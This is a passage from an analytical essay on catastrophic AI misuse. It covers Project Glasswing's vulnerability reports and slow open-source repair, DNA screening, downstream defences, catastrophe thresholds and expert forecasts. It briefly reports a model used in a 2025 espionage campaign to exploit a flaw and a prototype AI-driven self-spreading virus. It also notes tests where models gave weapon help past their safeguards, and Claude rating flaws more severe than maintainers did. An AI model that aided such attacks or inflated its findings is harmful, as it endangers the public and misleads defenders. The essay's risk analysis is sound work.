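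The model has a fixed stock of flaws, but in practice developers keep writing new code, much of it now with AI. They can scan that code before releasing it, and so search it before attackers do. Searching first matters more if both sides use similar AI models, because attackers will then tend to find the flaws that defenders have already found.

Defenders can also give attackers less to search by removing features that few people need. This shrinks the attack surface, the part of a system that an outsider can reach. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that reducing the attack surface is "the one thing that reliably works". If the program had five flaws instead of ten, the 65% floor would fall to 41%.

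### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic made a large-scale attempt to let defenders search for software flaws before attackers could. Under Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early use of its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Two years earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had proposed giving defenders this kind of head start while frontier models are ahead of widely available ones.

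Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check some of the model's findings before they are reported, but by November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early numbers of reports and fixes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

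| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported six to seven new flaws for each new fix. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports still had no known fix more than five months later. Some of these unresolved reports may have been duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

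#### Why repair is slow

Maintainers have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average probably covers only completed fixes, which would leave out the slowest ones.

Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster than open-source maintainers can. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, its users fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available Claude model. In the five months from late May to early November, open-source maintainers made about 530 known fixes for flaws that Anthropic had reported. AI therefore already speeds up repair for defenders who have staff and control their software, but much less for the volunteers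 who maintain code that many of those companies depend on.

Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its vetting programme for security professionals in October, creating three levels of access. More defenders can now search for flaws, which could add to the backlog of fixes. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic acknowledges the problem and promises to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

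#### How serious the flaws are

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic suggests. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

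If many of the flaws are minor, Glasswing's totals overstate how much it has protected people. But the backlog would also be less dangerous in that case, so this criticism weakens the case for both optimism and alarm about the project.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. It could equally mean that the flaws were fixed before attackers could use them, which was Glasswing's purpose. The figure also excludes flaws that are still secret, and attacks that victims have not noticed are hard to count.

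#### The race to exploit a flaw

AI can use a weakness to break into a system within hours, far less time than a two-week repair. Claude did so in one example from the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.

Keeping a flaw secret used to protect software while the developer fixed it. Companies that find flaws conventionally give the developer 90 days before publishing the details, assuming that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic now sees more cases where someone else does. By VulnCheck's count, the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, although the rise may have been less sudden because Anthropic updates its records in batches.

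Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a disclosure deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline gives developers a stronger reason to fix flaws quickly, and users learn sooner that they are exposed. But attackers also learn about any flaw that remains unfixed, and the slow repairs of 2026 suggest there could be many. Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for flaws that cannot be fixed so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

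A fix also protects only the users who install it. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) explain why installing fixes is hard for operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals. These operators' systems have to run continuously, include old equipment, and leave little time for testing changes. An update that crashes a water plant could do as much harm as an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which defenders gain the advantage, may therefore arrive years sooner for web browsers than for infrastructure.

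The evidence so far supports the fifth premise for software that is repaired slowly. But AI models can help write and test fixes as well as find flaws, so repair could in principle catch up.

### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first vaccines backed by large trials only that December, and most of the world waited longer. AI can help design vaccines, but design already took far less time than trials, manufacturing and distribution.

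A biological attack may take months or years to prepare, as a vaccine may take to develop, but the attacker can work in secret, while defenders may not know that they need a vaccine until people fall ill. The attacker can fail repeatedly and still cause an epidemic with one success. An intruder also needs only one flaw to enter a computer network, but the owner can usually shut the network down and restore it from backups.

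Respirators and better ventilation protect against many airborne diseases, including new ones, so governments can buy them before knowing which pathogen they will face. If they wait for an outbreak, they have to manufacture and install equipment while the disease spreads. The speed of biological defence therefore depends partly on how much a country spends beforehand.

#### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can stop some attacks, because a digital design cannot harm anyone until it is made into a physical molecule. They compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, one screening system, does this without revealing the customer's order or the contents of its database, which could help an attacker.

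AI has already exposed a weakness in screening for dangerous proteins. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which protein-design tools produced altered versions of these proteins that existing screening did not reliably detect. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised screening methods detected far more of the altered versions. Defenders caught up in this case, much as they do when they repair a software flaw, but the researchers expect further advances in protein design to require stronger screening soon.

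Screening practices vary widely between DNA suppliers, and supplier checks do not cover laboratories that make DNA on their own machines. Chan and colleagues recommend verifying customers' identities, judging a sequence by its likely biological function as well as its resemblance to known hazards, and building tamper-resistant screening into the machines. Even complete screening would not stop an attacker who obtained a pathogen from nature or stole it from a laboratory.

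#### Detecting an outbreak early

Early detection matters a great deal when an infection spreads exponentially. If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak four weeks earlier means the response begins when one-sixteenth as many people have caught the disease. Health agencies in many countries test sewage for known viruses such as polio. Finding an unfamiliar virus is harder because it requires sequencing much of the genetic material in a sample and recognising what doesn't belong.

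AI could help search for unusual genomes, an ability that is of little use to attackers. Chan and colleagues list AI-assisted surveillance among proposals for developing protective technology before harmful uses mature, along with early access to frontier models for trusted defenders. But an early warning only gives a government time to respond, and a government without respirators, laboratories or a plan may be able to do little with that time.

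The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for a pandemic than for hacking, though the delay comes more from slow physical work and poor preparation than from any gap in AI ability.

### Defences downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model, where attacks happen. They expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, and they think this gives institutions time to respond.

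In phishing, for example, a request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the user plans to send it to willing customers or to victims, so the model cannot detect the harmful plan. But an email provider can see that a message went to thousands of strangers from a suspicious address, and a browser can block the fake website it links to. These defences work whichever model the criminal used, or if the criminal used none.

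Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. Anthropic could not tell from its conversations with biologists whether their work would lead to medicines or weapons, and attackers can now download capable hacking models that no company monitors. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

The main objection is that some harms leave defenders no time to adapt. Banks can learn from repeated frauds, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions. The extreme version of this worry is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future technology could make civilisation's devastation likely by default.

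The more attempts a downstream defence faces, the more reliable it has to be. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts would be excellent against phishing, but against 30 independent attempts to start a pandemic, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least once. Righetti's estimates imply only about one biological attack every 20 years even with AI coaching, so 30 attempts would take about six centuries. Relying on strong downstream defences is reasonable if one expects attempts to be that rare, but expecting dozens within a few years is a good reason to restrict models as well.

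The two positions also overlap. DNA screening, outbreak detection and respirators are all downstream defences, so people who fear a pandemic have as much reason to want them as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The two sides disagree about what to do until those defences work. Restricting the most dangerous capabilities for a year or two may be worthwhile, but much less so if nobody uses the time to build defences.

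### Societal adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan such defences. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability after it has spread, without changing the capability or who has it. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can intervene through avoidance before the dangerous use, defence before the initial harm, and remedy before the wider effects.

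One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. The initial harm would be the loss of power, and the wider effects would include deaths in hospitals and economic damage.

| Intervention | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the attack less likely | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
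| Defence | Make an attempted attack less likely to cut the power | AI that finds and fixes flaws; sharing warnings between operators |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after the power fails | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

The threat of prosecution may not deter terrorists, so avoidance could be weak here. Defence depends on fixes that grid operators struggle to install. Remedy, such as a backup generator at a hospital, works without anyone having to predict how the attacker will get in, and the same generator is just as useful after a storm. But backup power would do little against an attack that left equipment needing months of repairs, since most backup supplies last for hours or days.

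Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They admit that the cycle can be slow. Smoking rates, for example, fell only after decades of effort, although the danger was well understood. They also recognise that some harms may become irreversible if left unchecked even briefly, and for those society has to act on forecasts instead of experience.

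Project Glasswing completed the first steps of this cycle for software within months, but measurement is still poor. Its dashboard counts the flaws that maintainers have fixed but not the computers that have received the fixes. An electricity company that must wait for its next scheduled shutdown to install an update remains exposed until then, and attackers can study the published fix to identify the flaw.

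## How large the harm could be, and how likely

The argument's sixth premise is that the worst misuse of AI would be catastrophic. People who agree on how much damage an attack could do may still disagree about this premise, because lawmakers, companies and researchers define catastrophe very differently.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

SB 53, a 2025 Californian law on frontier AI, sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. A risk qualifies if a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI-enabled terrorism, says in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that he and his colleagues took the same figures from frontier AI laws.

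Other thresholds are much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is meant to prevent "severe harm". Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about large disease outbreaks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the devastation of civilisation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

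| Definition | Human toll | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000 deaths | At least $1 trillion |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| Bostrom | 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion deaths | Half of world output lost for over a decade |

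Either the human toll or the economic damage is enough to meet each definition. Saeri and colleagues require 20,000 times as many deaths as SB 53 but only 100 times as much damage. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but cost more than $100 billion, so a similar disaster would qualify in their study on cost alone. They also count intangible harms, such as the global collapse of democracy, and acknowledge that the measures on their scale may not be equivalent.

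SB 53 covers an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A bombing that terrorists plan with a chatbot does not qualify, however many people it kills. On a literal reading, neither does a cyberattack in which a person closely directs the model. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, much as assessments of marginal risk do. Because it counts single incidents, it leaves out the diffuse harm from fake media.

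An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The history of terrorism partly supports this. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), notes that Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins killed with his anthrax letters. Bergen also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

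### Frequency times severity

Conventional attacks are common but limited, while engineered pandemics would be rare but could be enormous. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a model from insurance that puts both on one scale. If $N(t)$ events happen in $t$ years and event $i$ causes a loss $Z_i$, the total loss is:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

If events happen at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the size of each loss does not depend on how many there are, the expected loss is frequency times severity:

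$$E[X(t)] = \lambda t \times E[Z]$$

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, split the frequency of catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts and the share that succeed. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both, but are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because the physical obstacles remain. These judgements cover only the direction of change.

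Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker will start an epidemic. Because such an epidemic could kill millions, the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year. With AI coaching and no new safeguards, he thinks it would rise to about 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). Terrorism of all kinds kills fewer than 10,000 people in a typical recent year, so AI would have to more than double those deaths to match the 12,000 it would add to the expected toll from epidemics. At the bottom of Righetti's range, however, conventional attacks would deserve at least as much attention as epidemics.

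Righetti's central figures are 0.15% for the current yearly chance and 2.5 million for the death toll. Multiplying them gives 3,750 deaths, nearly twice his estimate of 2,000. The gap is probably because he reports the median of many simulations. A few very deadly simulated epidemics raise the average much more than the median. The average is the better guide to expected harm, and it depends heavily on the worst cases.

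#### Harms that spread by themselves

The worst cases usually involve something that spreads without further work by the attacker. Someone who wants to double the damage from bombs needs roughly twice as many bombs. With a contagious disease, each victim can infect others. If each case infects $R$ more people, the total number of cases after $g$ rounds of infection is:

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots + R^g$$

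When $R$ is 0.9, the outbreak dies out after about ten cases on average. When $R$ is 2, one case leads to more than 2 million after 20 rounds of transmission, unless immunity or countermeasures slow the spread. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, which limited the harm Ivins could do with a few letters. The 1918 influenza, which nobody designed, killed roughly 50 million people, so a pathogen can almost certainly cause a catastrophe by any of these thresholds except perhaps Bostrom's. Whether an attacker could produce one that spreads so well is much less certain.

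Malicious software can copy itself too. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on the victims' hardware. If criminals built something similar, they would not have to pay for the computation.

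80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* argues that even the most damaging cyberattacks would not come close to causing human extinction, and that the greater danger is hackers gaining access to other weapons. This seems right, since damage to computers kills people mainly by disrupting hospitals, power and other services. A self-spreading cyberattack could cross the financial thresholds in the table much more easily than the higher thresholds for deaths.

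### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technologies so dangerous that civilisation could not survive them without changing how it governs itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

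In his best-known thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. Real nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Scientists did not know that this would be so before they studied the physics, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky. The argument from this example has four premises:

1. Technological development continues.
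2. It eventually produces a weapon that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction cheaply and without rare skills.
3. At least a few people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
4. Governments cannot reliably stop them, because police cannot watch everyone and no authority can make every country cooperate.

Bostrom calls the situation described in the last two premises the "semi-anarchic default condition". If all four premises hold, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely unless society leaves that condition. He claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but not that he has proved it. He describes other vulnerabilities, such as weapons that give powerful states a strong incentive to attack first.

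AI is mainly relevant to the second premise. It could make existing weapons easier to produce or speed up the invention of new ones. 80,000 Hours notes that scientists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. This estimate is a personal judgement about dangers nobody has yet identified.

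#### Objections

A black ball may not exist. Making something very destructive might always require rare materials, a large organisation or a long time. Humanity has survived its many inventions so far, which is some evidence for this view. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because if a civilisation had drawn a black ball, nobody would be left to observe its record.

Bostrom's threshold is also hard to reach, even in his own example. Suppose one in a million people made a bomb at home and each bomb killed 100,000 people. That would mean 8,000 bombs and 800 million deaths, about a third fewer than his threshold of 1.2 billion. Civilisation might still collapse, but governments would surely respond long before the last bomb went off. They would have less opportunity to respond to a highly contagious pathogen, since a single release could be enough.

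A technology's danger also depends on what else people have invented. A virus that would devastate a country without vaccines might do limited damage in one with good respirators and fast testing. Bostrom accepts this and recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

The hypothesis is also nearly true by definition. Devastation would confirm it, and if society prevents the devastation, Bostrom can say that society has left the default condition. The real disagreement is about whether such a technology is coming and how drastic prevention would have to be.

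#### The case against mass surveillance

Bostrom uses a "high-tech panopticon" to illustrate the drastic prevention that some vulnerabilities might require. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He recognises that a government could use such a system to oppress people.

Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were planning an attack, and the system caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be guilty. The officers would have to investigate all of them, and a malicious officer would know how to avoid detection.

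By giving one authority a view of everybody's life, the system could also cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled centralisation of power at more than 10% within five years, even with practical mitigations, and gave the same estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. The system could reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by increasing the risk from centralised power. Screening DNA orders or controlling nuclear material is much less intrusive, because inspectors watch a few dangerous supplies instead of the whole population. Such controls would fail against a weapon that people could make from ordinary materials, but nobody has shown that AI will lead to one.

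### What forecasters expect

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical virology, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on models and better screening of DNA orders. Most experts did not expect a model to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the survey appeared.

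Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters later gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. A different group had predicted the jump to 1.5%, so this was not a reversal, but the jump had not become the general view after a model met the condition. The 77 forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance of 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more.

Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in the Active Site trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

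These forecasts include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they could understate AI's effect on misuse. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3% and AI did not affect them, a rise to 0.7% would mean the chance of a deliberate outbreak had nearly quadrupled, from 0.15% to 0.55%.

#### The Delphi study

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were much more pessimistic. They took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, they put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Among the five most severe risks, the highest reported figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes both misuse and misalignment.

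A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly seven times Parry and colleagues' median. Much of the gap could come from differences in the questions. Parry and colleagues asked about an outbreak, which is only one kind of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues' financial threshold is a tenth as high. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high estimates can raise. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%.

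The figures are also hard to combine. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks a chance above 5%. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be:

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 0.89$$

Probably few of the experts would endorse an 89% chance. The risks overlap heavily, so the total could be far lower, and some experts may have given each risk a moderately high number without considering the sum. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is better evidence of which risks experts consider most serious than of how likely a catastrophe is.

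#### Predictions about a first attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. It covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Casper, who wrote it with three co-authors, told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

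Predictions about how an attack will happen can be tested only if there is one. Even then, Casper's prediction about the model would be wrong only if the attack used a closed model with good safeguards, and many people would call the safeguards poor because they had failed. The prediction would be more informative if independent testers rated models' safeguards before any attack.

### Warnings that have come due

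In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already fill in some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, which would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his warning as a belief that AI could enable such attacks by 2025 or 2026.

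That period ended in July 2026 without a known attack of this kind. But Amodei had predicted a substantial risk of the capability, not an attack, and only if there were no safeguards. Developers added safeguards to their closed models, so that condition was only partly met. Judging by the 2025 Active Site trial, the capability seems to have arrived more slowly than he feared, at least for novices. By June 2026 Anthropic thought its best model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Because "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, nobody can score the forecast properly.

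Righetti cites an older forecast, a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Such an attack did literally happen, since Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. However, Bergen quotes the former head of the CIA's operations against the bombers, who said the victims died from the blasts, not the chlorine. Anyone who read the survey as a warning of mass poisoning would therefore consider it a false alarm.

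Bergen describes other fears that came to little. The Islamic State at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only low-concentration mustard gas. In three plots he recounts, militants tried to make the poison ricin but never used it. The Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of an exaggerated fear that Saddam Hussein might give such weapons to terrorists. By Bergen's figures, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians, twice the number of deaths in Parry and colleagues' definition of a catastrophic outbreak.

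Bergen nevertheless thinks AI and synthetic biology may finally lower the barriers. He finds today's warnings more credible partly because they come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. That is a weak reason, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful the product is. Tests of what the models can do are better evidence.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

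By early December 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years, and no AI-enabled terrorist attack had been publicly identified as crossing even SB 53's threshold. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still fits a quiet record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

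Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. It would take 300 such years to rule out a rate of 1% a year. The record is also almost useless for choosing between the forecasts above, because four years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% and 92% likely if it were 2%.

The record is even less informative if AI is making attacks easier. If the rate doubled every year, the expected number of catastrophes over four years would be $\lambda + 2\lambda + 4\lambda + 8\lambda = 15\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the rate in the first year. The record would then be consistent with any first-year rate up to 0.2, which implies a rate of up to 3.2 in the fifth year. Three catastrophes next year is not a reasonable forecast, but four years without one are not enough to rule it out. Carpenter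 and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past experience.

Sceptics can fairly reply that a claim needs other support if no quiet year can weaken it. The statistical argument that defends a forecast of 0.3% a year would defend a forecast of 0.003% equally well. Two sceptical accounts suggest where attention should go in the meantime. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the terrorists who were preparing to attack it.

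Years without a catastrophe count against the most alarming claims. If catastrophes had been happening at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would have been only 2%. Failed and foiled attempts could be more informative than catastrophes because they should be more common. If AI were already enabling many people to attempt biological attacks, police and doctors would probably have discovered some of the attempts, although a careful attacker might escape notice.

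Other support has to come from measuring the earlier steps towards an attack. Bergen cites a study by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that was not publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. This is evidence that safeguards fail, but not that anyone could turn the answers into a working weapon. Laboratory trials partly test whether people could do so, and a large effect in a new trial should raise people's estimates even if no attack has happened.

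Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for severe AI risks, in which one group would write detailed scenarios and an independent group of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Separating the groups matters because a vivid story can seem more likely as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less likely. The underwriters would have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, but they would have to state numbers and assumptions that other people could challenge.
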